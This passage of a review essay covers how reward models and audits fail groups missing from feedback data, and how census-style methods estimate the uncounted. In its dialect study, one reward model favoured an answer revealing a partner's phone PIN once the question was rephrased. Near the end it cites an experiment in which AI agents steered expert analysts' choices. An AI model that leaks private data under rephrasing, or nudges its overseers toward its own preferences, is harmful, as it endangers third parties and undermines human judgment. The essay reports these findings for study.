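*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. In the paper's example, a company asks its customers for feedback on a college-admissions chatbot. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users but seriously harms students who depend on the grant.

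They prove that a reward model fitted to such choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating another. The Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but can underweight how much it matters to them. Suppose the grant information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and wastes 1 point's worth of every other student's time. If 20% of raters have low incomes, the information is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of raters choose the answer without it.

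Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The developer could instead ask raters for numerical scores and fit the average, which would favour including the grant information. But if no low-income students are among the raters, the average is −1 point, and the fitted model again leaves the grant out.

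Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer, to show where raters disagree for reasons the model has no data on. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores when they used only the helpfulness choices, 77% with only the harmlessness choices, and 53% with both combined. The method thus detected that raters were applying different standards without any record of who had applied which, and it could do so because both standards were in the data.

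*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model meant to fit its scores to each user instead of averaging across users. It infers what kind of user someone is from a few of their choices and scores answers accordingly. Natasha Jaques, one of the researchers, explained the need for this to GeekWire with a version of the financial-aid story. According to GeekWire, four questions are enough to learn what sort of answers a user will choose.

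This lets people who were missing from training express their preferences later, if they use the chatbot. A low-income student could reveal an interest in costs through those four choices. But the model learned what such choices imply from earlier raters. If none of those raters cared much about costs, the model may treat the student as a better-off user who likes detail.

### Training for the worst-off group

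Another approach keeps one chatbot for everybody but changes whose score counts. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin by showing how a single reward model fails a minority. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with conflicting tastes, then varied the groups' sizes. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
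|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so it would have served the minority better at ratios of 2 to 1 and above. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the minimum harm to a group with distinctive preferences grows as its share of raters falls towards zero.

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to make the lowest group's score as high as possible. If nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, an algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the experiment, the algorithm sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds.

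GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots' answers with the original chatbot's on 50 test questions. On one set of preferences, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%. However, the MaxMin training data had equal numbers from each group, so the fairer comparison is with a chatbot trained with a single reward model on equal groups, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise finds that it helps to keep different preferences separate when learning rewards. In a controlled setting, this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

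The minimum in MaxMin-RLHF covers only the groups found by clustering raters, so it leaves out any group with no raters. If no poorer students rate the college chatbot, the lowest-scoring group will be some group of better-off students, and the chatbot will be trained to suit them. The developer could add "poorer students" as a group by hand, but would have none of those students' choices from which to learn their scores.

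A listed group can still lose out, because the method has to compare one group's scores with another's. Poddar and colleagues point out that choices between two answers reveal only the difference in their scores. In the college example, the difference is 0.41 for better-off students and 2.94 for poorer ones, and the developer has to decide which answer scores zero for each group. The rule (ignoring β) gives the waiver answer 12% of the time if each group's less preferred answer scores zero, and 88% of the time if its preferred answer does.

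### What a small group can borrow from the others

When a group has few raters, its separate reward model has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments with smaller minorities and found that the two groups fared similarly only once the minority's share reached about 20%. Their alternative describes answers by a set of traits, which might include brevity or correctness. It learns the traits from everyone's choices, and the weight each group gives them from that group's own choices.

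They tested this on three tasks: film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. In the first two, computer programs replaced human raters. For the reviews, a small language model continued a text from its opening words. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also liked them short. On the maths problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority cared more about brevity and the minority about step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks.

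| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep helped most when the minority was small. With a 1% minority, it closed nearly half the gap between MaxMin's score on reviews and the score with known preferences. On maths, MaxMin did better than SharedRep once the minority reached 15%. SharedRep's maths score was highest when the minority was smallest, so it seems to have gained little on maths from the minority's own choices.

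Reducing a group's share of the feedback from 1% to zero differs from reducing it from 5% to 1%, because it removes all direct evidence of that group's preferences. Better-off students can still teach the model to recognise answers that explain how to pay for college, since some of them like such answers, but they can't teach it how much weight poorer students would give that trait. Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for every group that shrinks as the total number of choices across all groups grows. That bound can't hold for a group that made no choices, because any weights would fit its empty record. Their analysis also assumes that the developer knows each rater's group.

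### Reward models and African American Language

The experiments described so far used invented groups. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 widely used reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak but that is rare in preference data. The researchers took 1,843 questions from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used published rules to translate the questions and answers from mainstream English into African American Language. An accurate reward model should still score the better answer higher after translation.

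All 17 models did worse on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored mainstream texts higher than their translations into African American Language, but this may partly reflect the quality of the translations. Speakers of African American Language rated the output of one of the two sets of translation rules 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. This test was also imperfect, because the texts were mostly social media posts with no question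 attached.

Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models they tested favoured replies in mainstream English when the question was in African American Language. This would push a chatbot to answer in mainstream English. It is less clear whether this goes against what speakers want. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

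The "better" answers in the main test came from the original dataset, on the assumption that translation leaves preferences unchanged. The 4-point drop therefore shows that reward models handle the dialect less well, but not whether its speakers would have chosen different answers. Mire and colleagues suggest that the dialect's rarity in preference data partly explains the drop, though they did not test this by retraining a model on more data in the dialect.

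Another audit, *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), compared reward models with the choices of real groups of people across nine traits, including age, gender and ethnicity. It measured how well the models agreed with each group and whether they favoured answers associated with particular groups, and found significant differences. It also proposes a method for reducing them. Measuring agreement with a group requires its members' choices, so this part of the audit, like MaxMin-RLHF, cannot cover a group whose members gave no feedback.

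### Choosing whose preferences to collect

If the gap comes from who gives feedback, a developer can choose more carefully whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who has written profiles of many people and uses an AI model to guess each person's choices. The developer can get real answers for only 20% of the comparisons.

Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) rates each possible question by multiplying three quantities. The first is how wrong the AI's guess is likely to be. The second is a weight that the developer can raise for a priority group. The third is larger for people whose choices the AI guesses badly overall. In the main setting, members of the priority group count double. Someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.77 gets about 26% more weight than someone at 0.82. WAPA asks the question with the highest product,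 updates the score of the person who answered, and repeats.

The researchers tested this on collections of invented people with computer-generated preferences, and hid the preferences until the method queried them. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting training labels for the African collection, where 100 is perfect. The priority group is a random tenth of the people.

| How the developer spends the budget | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
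|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, main setting | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Asking random questions removed about a fifth of the error, as expected when a fifth of the labels become exact. WAPA removed nearly half. Favouring the priority group raised its score by 4 points and lowered everyone else's scores only slightly.

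Ding and colleagues then trained chatbots on these labels and tested how well they predicted the choices of people not seen in training. They compared each chatbot with one trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true preferences. Across four collections, and for both new and familiar people, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the gap between those two baselines, while the best rival method closed 50% to 59%. The absolute differences were small, with WAPA's average score only 0.3 to 0.5 points above that rival's. For new people whose descriptions resembled the priority group, WAPA beat a method that collects feedback on the AI's least certain guesses by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

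In a small trial, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited a given profile. WAPA's average rank was about the same as that of the chatbot trained on true preferences (2.30 against 2.31), but WAPA came first less often (27% of the time against 38%). The judges matched answers to a written description, so the trial doesn't show whether the people described would have been satisfied.

These results are encouraging evidence about new individuals, but they came from the same collections as the old ones, and the chatbot received a profile of each person. The results are much weaker evidence about a kind of person nobody thought to describe. WAPA can direct questions only to people on the developer's list.

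The method also relies on other AI models to estimate where the predictions are wrong. Suppose the AI predicts that a poorer student would choose the short answer 60% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. If the other models predict the true figure, WAPA estimates an error of 0.35 on its scale. If they make the same error as the AI, the estimate falls to 0.24, and the student is less likely to get a question. The method is therefore most likely to overlook people whom every model gets wrong in the same way.

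### When reward models might get absent people right

A group's absence does no harm if its members would have chosen the same answers as the raters. For example, nearly everyone wants correct arithmetic and working code. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by their average value when hidden differences between people add the same kind of random noise to every answer's value. The ranking can go wrong when a hidden trait such as income changes the value of one answer much more than another.

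Raters can also choose on other people's behalf. A well-off rater who knows that application fees deter some students may choose the answer about fee waivers, particularly if told to pick the one that would help applicants most.

Pretraining is another reason for optimism. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, probably including accounts of poverty and advice about financial aid. If a student writes that her family can't afford the fee, the reward model may rank the waiver answer first even though no poorer student ever rated anything, because her message supplies the missing context. The dialect experiment supports this view to some extent. The models were right on 70% to 89% of the original texts, and their accuracy fell by only 4 points on average in a dialect that is rare in preference data. But Mire and colleagues warn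 that pretraining can also pass on racial biases, so the model may rely on a stereotype where feedback is missing. Pretraining also helps less when the student never mentions money.

To find out whether reward models generalise correctly, researchers could remove a real group's choices from the training data and then test the model on them. They would need a second model, trained with the group included, to measure how much the omission reduced accuracy. Repeating the comparison with models that have had little pretraining would show how much pretraining contributes. Researchers could mention the person's circumstances in only half the test questions.

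The test should report accuracy separately for questions where the group disagrees with the other raters. Suppose the group agrees with them on 90% of questions, where the model is right 80% of the time, and disagrees on 10%, where it is right only 20% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 74%, which looks respectable even though the model is usually wrong on the questions where the group's absence mattered. Measuring accuracy on the disputed questions to within 5 percentage points would take about 400 choices, far fewer than developers normally use to train a reward model.

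Ding and colleagues' test on new people comes closest to this design, but it used invented people and held out individuals rather than a whole group. Good results for several real groups would be stronger evidence, but would still leave some doubt about people who are harder to reach, since researchers can test only groups they have managed to recruit.

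## Can an audit detect people it never observed?

Researchers who test a reward model on a particular group have to know that the group exists. An auditor of the village's aid programme may not know whether any households lack phones. Suppose the auditor has only the phone company's records, which cover 780 households. Those records would be identical whether the village had 1,000 households, 220 of them without a phone, or 780 households that all had one.

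Let D(N) stand for the phone records of a village with N households, and let f be any procedure the auditor applies to them. If

D(780) = D(1,000), then f(D(780)) = f(D(1,000)).

The procedure gives the same answer for both villages, so it must be wrong about at least one. Even a compromise answer of 890 would be wrong by 110 households in each. This holds whether the procedure is a formula, an experienced investigator or an AI model. Ten more years of records wouldn't help, because households without phones would add nothing to them. The size of the village is therefore not identifiable from phone records. An auditor who knows from another source that about a fifth of households in the region have no phone could make a good guess.

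Some statistical methods produce an estimate of how many people are missing even when the data can't determine it. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) discusses a model in which each of N people has the same chance, π₀, of being missing from every record. The analyst knows only n, the number of people on record, so any combination where N(1 − π₀) is close to n fits fairly well. But the best fit is always N = n and π₀ = 0, so an analyst who chose it would conclude that nobody was missing, whatever the true size of the population.

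### What a second list adds

An auditor can use two lists and an extra assumption to estimate how many people are on neither list. The method is called capture-recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a clinic has a list of 400 people, a food bank has a list of 300, and 150 names appear on both. Half of the food bank's clients are therefore on the clinic's list. If they are as likely as anyone else to use the clinic, then the clinic's list covers half of the whole population:

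total = (400 × 300) ÷ 150 = 800.

The lists contain 550 different people, so the auditor estimates that 250 are on neither. No amount of data from the clinic alone could have produced this estimate.

Suppose another 200 people can't appear on either list, because both the clinic and the food bank ask for identity papers and these people have none. The lists stay the same and so does the estimate of 800, but the true population is 1,000. The method accounts for people who could have been on a list but happened not to be, not for people who had no chance of being listed, known as structural zeros.

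The estimate depends on the assumption that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The table shows what happens if this is wrong. The first column compares the odds of being a food bank client for people on the clinic's list with the odds for everyone else.

| Odds for clinic patients compared with others | People on neither list | Total population |
|---|---|---|
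| Half as high | 125 | 675 |
| The same | 250 | 800 |
| 1.8 times as high | 450 | 1,000 |
| Five times as high | 1,250 | 1,800 |

All four rows fit the two lists perfectly. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts state their assumption, justify it from what they know about the lists, and show how the estimate changes under other assumptions. If they can't justify any assumption, they should not publish an estimate. For people on the margins of society, the usual assumption probably gives a total that is too low, since someone who avoids one institution often avoids others.

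Sometimes an analyst can remove the dependence by splitting the population. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives an example with two regions. People in region A have a 90% chance of being on one list and a 10% chance of being on the other, while in region B the chances are reversed. With 500 people in each region, each list would have 500 names, but only 90 people would be on both, and the formula would give a total of 2,778. Applied to each region separately, it gives the correct total of 500 for each. This works only if the lists record where people live, or whatever else affects their chances of being on each list.

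A third list lets the analyst check whether the first two overlap unusually often among people on the third, but the analyst must then assume the same pattern holds among everyone else. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that this kind of assumption becomes harder to interpret as the number of lists grows. Someone without identity papers will also be missing from every list that requires them.

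### Estimating the chance of something new

Another method, the Good-Turing estimate, needs only one source. Suppose an aid hotline has received 1,000 calls, and 30 villages account for exactly one call each. The estimated chance that the next call will come from a village with no calls so far is the number of villages with exactly one call divided by the total number of calls, or 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%.

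If one of the 1,000 calls were set aside at random, there would be a 30 in 1,000 chance that none of the other 999 came from the same village, which would make its village look new. The next call has almost the same chance of coming from a village not yet in the data.

Chance alone also rarely leaves a large share of callers unobserved. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimate to study false statements by language models, quotes a bound under which the unseen share after 1,000 calls has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being ten percentage points above its average. But when the unseen share is very small, the estimate can still be wrong by a large fraction of that share. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that in some populations this proportional error persists however large the sample is.

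The 3% is a share of future calls, and those calls could come from five new villages or 500. Villages without a phone signal make no calls, so they have no effect on the estimate. It could be exactly right even if half the villages in the district had no signal. The method for estimating reporting rates from repeat calls also misses these villages. The 3% estimate also assumes that future calls will come from the same mix of callers, so a new phone mast would make it out of date.

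### Finding badly served groups within the data

Auditors can do more for people who are in the data, even if nobody has identified them as a group. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) train a second model to predict the audited model's errors. This requires only the audited model's predictions and the known outcomes for a modest sample of people. If the second model shows that the predictions are too low for older renters, for example, the auditor has found a group to investigate.

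A model f is "multiaccurate" if, for every test c in a chosen collection,

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α.

Here x is a person's data, y is the true outcome and α is a small tolerance. One test might set c to 1 for older renters and 0 for everyone else, while another sets it to −1 for older renters. Together they detect predictions that are too high or too low. Kim and colleagues also use the errors they find to correct the model. In experiments with face photographs, medical diagnosis and income, the corrections improved accuracy for minority groups without data on who belonged to them.

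The average covers only the kinds of people in the audit sample. If the sample contains no older renters, c is zero for everyone in it and any model passes. Kim and colleagues assume that important groups are "sufficiently represented". The assumption matters because they prove only that the share of wrong classifications in a group is at most 2(α + τ)/γ, where γ is the group's share of the population sampled and τ measures how poorly the tests capture the group's outcomes. If α is 0.01 and τ is zero, the limit is 20% for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but it rises to 100%, and so gives no protection, for a group that makes up a fiftieth.

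An auditor who checks many groups will find some bad results by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) addresses this with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. The auditor measures how much each group's results vary between draws, then sets margins of error wide enough to cover all the groups at once. The auditor can then certify groups for which the model works adequately, or flag groups for which it doesn't. Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, using data on 6,781 people. They searched 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for those whose rate of false alarms was more than five percentage points above average. They set the method so that at most about 10% of its flags would be mistakes.

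Small groups get wide margins. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the auditor picks a minimum group size, such as 1% of the data, above which the margins are about as narrow as the sample allows. A group a tenth of that size gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group at the minimum, and the formula gives no margin for a group with nobody in the data. The guarantee also covers only the population that was sampled. If an auditor samples the village's phone owners, a certificate that every group is well served covers only groups of phone owners, just as Togo's fairness check covered only households with matched phone records.

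### People in the data whose group is unknown

Many institutions never ask about race or sex, and when they do, some people decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reviews methods for these cases and notes that earlier surveys of the field mostly assumed complete demographic information.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) measures how much missing race and sex labels affect an audit's conclusion. The audit compared five ways of building a model for tasks such as predicting income or employment from US survey data, and recommended one of them. When Tomar hid some or all of the labels during model building, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit, it changed in 53.8% of cases. An auditor who sees a recommendation change therefore can't assume that missing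 labels are the cause. The comparison doesn't prove that missing labels have no effect, because the reruns used different samples of people, which made them more variable.

With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases. This figure overstates the evidence of harm because the change was often between two names for the same model. Two of the five methods rely on the labels, and without them they produce exactly the same model as ordinary training. When Tomar counted identical models once, the figure fell to 43.7%.

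Tomar kept all the labels when measuring how well each model treated each group. An auditor without them could not have made those measurements directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such an auditor would notice harm.

Tomar proposes nine items that every audit should include, among them how many labels are missing, whether some groups are more likely to lack them, and how well the model works for the worst-served group. New York City already requires some of this for hiring software. Its audits must include the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, but auditors may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Among 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that under 5% of the employers covered by the law publish these audits.

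### Detecting unusual cases

Some safeguards operate after a system is in use. A detector of unusual inputs compares each new case with the training data and raises an alert if the case looks too different. If a poor family in the village buys its first phone, its few weeks of calls may look different enough to raise an alert, and the agency can send someone to visit.

A family that never gets a phone won't trigger an alert. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to how many people are missing. Suppose a detector flags 90% of people from a group absent from training and 5% of everyone else. If 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to that group, the agency will get about 67 alerts, compared with about 50 if none do. It will get the same number of alerts whether or not another 500 members of the group exist who never apply.

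Some people who do appear in the data won't look unusual. A patient who lives far from a clinic may have the same bills as a healthier patient who lives nearby, so a detector that compares bills would not flag the distant patient.

### What an outside sample changes

To learn about the households without phones, the auditor could list every home in the village by walking through it, then visit 100 of them at random. On average, 30 would be poor, and 12 of those would have received money. Recall in that sample would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. These visits would be enough to reject the figure of 80% from the agency's own data. Phone records could not do this, however many there were, because they leave out households without phones.

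Statistical agencies check censuses in a similar way. Soon after a census, they run a post-enumeration survey, in which they interview a sample of households and look for the same people in the census. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains how the US Census Bureau estimates the true population with the capture and recapture formula, using the census as one list and the survey as the other. To keep the lists independent, the bureau makes a new list of addresses for the survey. It also allows for some people, such as renters, being harder to count.

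The latest American results come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022).

| Group | 2010 census | 2020 census |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.01% too many | 0.24% too few |
| Non-Hispanic white | 0.83% too many | 1.64% too many |
| Asian | 0.00% | 2.62% too many |
| Black | 2.06% too few | 3.30% too few |
| Hispanic | 1.54% too few | 4.99% too few |
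| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 4.88% too few | 5.64% too few |

Neither error for the whole population was clearly different from zero, but only because people missed in some places offset people counted twice in others. The survey estimated that the 2020 census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly, although the bureau added estimated records to make up for some of them. The rise in the Hispanic undercount was statistically significant, while the rises for Black people and people on reservations were not. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists these last two groups among those that American censuses persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020, so a future auditor would know to look for them.

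Australia's most recent results show a larger contrast. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2021 Census overcount and undercount* puts the undercount at 0.7% for the whole population and 17.4% for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Part of that contrast comes from the method. When nobody in a home responds, the bureau adds estimated people to the census but leaves their Indigenous status blank, so they count towards the national total but not towards the Indigenous or non-Indigenous totals. It is fairer to compare the 17.4% with the undercount for non-Indigenous people, which is 5.1%, still less than a third as large.

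New Zealand counted 98.9% of its population in 2023 by adding records from other government agencies to the census forms, according to Stats NZ's *2023 Census Counts Nearly 99 Percent Of The Population*. South Africa's 2022 census missed 31% of the population. The demographer Tom Moultrie, quoted in GroundUp's *“Implausible” 2022 census cost R4-billion*, calls this the highest undercount the United Nations Population Division has ever recorded. He also has doubts about the survey used to estimate the undercount.

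### When the outside sample has gaps of its own

A coverage survey can miss the same people as the census. For American children under five, the 2020 survey found an undercount of 2.79%, but an estimate from birth, death and migration records put it at 5.4%. Parents who leave a baby off a census form may also forget to mention the baby to an interviewer, which could explain the difference. The two lists would then overlap too much, as in the lower rows of the clinic table, and the formula would underestimate the population.

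The survey found that the census had missed 2.25% of men aged 18 to 29, while the records suggested it had counted slightly too many. The National Academies think the results probably differ because the survey left out student housing, where the census had serious problems. The survey also excludes nursing homes and remote parts of Alaska, so its results can't show census errors there.

Estimates based on birth records also depend on assumptions. For Hispanic children under five, they ranged from a slight overcount to a 14% undercount. Most of this range depended on whether the bureau classified a baby as Hispanic based on the mother alone or on either parent. As with the corrected count of Americans without credit records, an error in the outside source becomes an error in the estimate of who is missing.

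In the American survey, the share of occupied homes without a completed interview rose from 3.6% in 2010 to 16.8% in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The people interviewers failed to reach may be the ones the census missed. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If misspellings hid 15 of the 150 names shared by the clinic and the food bank, the estimated population would rise from 800 to 889.

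The US Commerce Department's inspector general audited the survey in *The Census Bureau Should Address Challenges from the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025). Among other things, the inspector general wanted the bureau to ensure that analysts review doubtful matches. According to the Census Project's *Inspector General Questions Validity of 2020 Census Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025), the bureau disputed the audit's conclusions but accepted that it could strengthen future surveys.

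### Testing a company's model from outside

Auditors with their own data on a group can sometimes tell whether a company trained its model on too few members of that group, without seeing the training data. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a method for doing this. The auditors must be able to send cases to the model and see its answers, and must know roughly how the company trained it.

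The auditor trains a comparison model on data with the right mix of groups, then trains another program to tell it apart from the company's model by how accurate each is on batches of cases. Models tend to do better on cases close to their training examples, so if the company trained its model on too few women, the program will be better at telling the models apart for one sex than for the other. The auditor repeats the exercise with pairs of models that were both trained on the right mix to find out how large a difference could arise by chance.

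Juarez and colleagues tested the method on models that predict income from Californian census data, where the right mix was half men and half women. They compared it with a simpler check that tests only for lower accuracy on women. The last two columns show how well each method distinguished models trained on too few women from balanced ones, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Men in training data | Model's accuracy on men | Model's accuracy on women | Simple check | Black-box audit |
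|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 76.7% | 80.3% | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A model trained without any women's records was almost as accurate for women as for men, so the simple check had little to detect. The black-box audit nearly always detected that women were missing, but it did no better than chance when women made up 40% of the data. The simple check did better than the audit when the researchers left non-white people out of one set of face photographs, scoring 0.996 against 0.80.

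The audit works despite the negative result about the village because the auditor supplies the missing data. It can test only groups the auditor has thought of and has records for, and those records must include the kind of data the model uses. An auditor can give an income model a woman's census answers, but can't give the village's model calling records for a household without a phone.

### How rarely anyone looks

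Published audits are scarce in many of the places where governments use these systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for Eticas, searched for audits and assessments of systems already in use in the Global South, which they define as Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. They counted fewer than twenty published over the past decade, and between ten and fifteen on the strictest definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

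They define an audit as a structured, independent evaluation of a specific system that is in use or close to it. The evaluation must examine the system's training data, behaviour or effects and document the findings. Journalism, advocacy and reviews of a country's general readiness for AI do not qualify. By this definition, they found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

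The total depends on how they group the evidence. They mention thirteen lighter assessments by Eticas and more than a dozen by a Chilean university, which together would exceed twenty if each system counted separately. They also call the audit of Robot Laura "second-party" in some places and "third-party" in others, a difference that matters for judging how independent the audit was.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in the result. Eticas makes its money from audits, its own work makes up much of the count, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Their main recommendation, that funders should require and pay for independent evaluations, would create more work for firms like Eticas. They may also have missed audits that received little publicity. But even if the true number were three times as high, it would be at most about 60 for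 all these regions over ten years.

A few of the audits did bring in outside data. Three academic studies in India tested commercial face- and speech-recognition services on Indian faces and voices, and found that the services performed much worse on these than on Western test sets. The researchers could test the services by sending them photographs and recordings. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links government records about people in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access, so it published its planned method instead.

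## Can a language model name the people its data left out?

An auditor who has only phone records can't learn from them whether anyone in the village lacks a phone. A language model reviewing the same records could still warn that they leave out poor households, because its training text is an outside source, like a census, and probably includes surveys, news stories and aid agencies' reports about people without phones.

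The model still can't detect the missing households from the records, so its accuracy depends on how well its training text describes places like the village. Nobody collected that text to count people, and a user can rarely trace an answer to its source in the text.

A model could help an evaluator by naming a group that may be missing, estimating the group's size, or describing what its members need. These tasks require different amounts of knowledge, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

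### Spotting a faulty prediction target

A related skill is noticing when a system predicts the wrong thing. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for a child-welfare hotline deciding which calls to investigate, a health system deciding which patients to enrol in a care programme, and an employment service deciding whom to train. Each needs to predict what would happen to a person without its help, but its records include both people it helped and people it didn't.

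Suppose a hotline has investigated 50 of 100 similar children. Because of the services that followed, callers report only 10% of those 50 again, compared with 40% of the other 50. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the next similar child's risk at 25%, but the risk without an investigation is 40%. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk had the same fault.

Each request described the task and a dataset's columns and gave ten example rows. An answer succeeded if its code used an accepted way of estimating what a person's outcome would be if they received no help, such as learning only from people who had received none. Another language model marked the answers, and in a check on the newer models' answers, its marks matched those of one of the researchers in 104 of 105 cases. The table gives the success rates for six older models and five that were available in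 September 2026.

| What the request explained | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How help affects outcomes, and what the predictions are for | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How help affects outcomes, and what the predictions are for | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
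| The exact target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models succeeded in 448 of 450 answers when given a plain description of the setting, so they could solve the problem. Without the description, they usually failed, except in employment. Zhang and Coston suspect the employment data gave the models an advantage, because researchers who study this problem have used that dataset for decades.

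The newer models mentioned the fault more often than they fixed it. Without a hint, 80% of their child-welfare answers and 42% of their healthcare answers explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes. In 57% of child-welfare answers, the models mentioned the problem but wrote code that did not address it. This failure matters less when a model is used as a reviewer than as a programmer, because someone else can act on its warning.

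The study is weaker evidence about whether models can name missing people. Zhang and Coston did not test whether models notice a proxy label, or a mismatch between the people in the data and the people a system is meant to serve. In the healthcare task, the correct answer was a prediction of spending, so a model could succeed without noticing that spending is a poor measure of illness. The datasets also had a column showing who had received help, whereas phone records have no column for households without phones.

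Analysts might not make up for what a model overlooks. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave AI agents randomly chosen preferences about how to analyse data, including which population to study. Expert analysts went along with the agents' preferences in 86% of choices.

### Naming a missing group

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried something closer to the task. Nineteen students met to recommend environmental policies for their university, and a tool built on GPT-4o used a transcript of their discussion to invent three people whose views were missing. It often proposed owners of small local businesses and the staff who maintain the university's buildings. The students said the tool raised perspectives they had overlooked, and it led some of them to ask an expert panel about small businesses.

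The tool's instructions helped it a lot by specifying that the people in the discussion were undergraduates, that the missing people should not be undergraduates, and that they might be other members of the university or local residents. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the tool did better than a facilitator asking "who isn't here?" would have.

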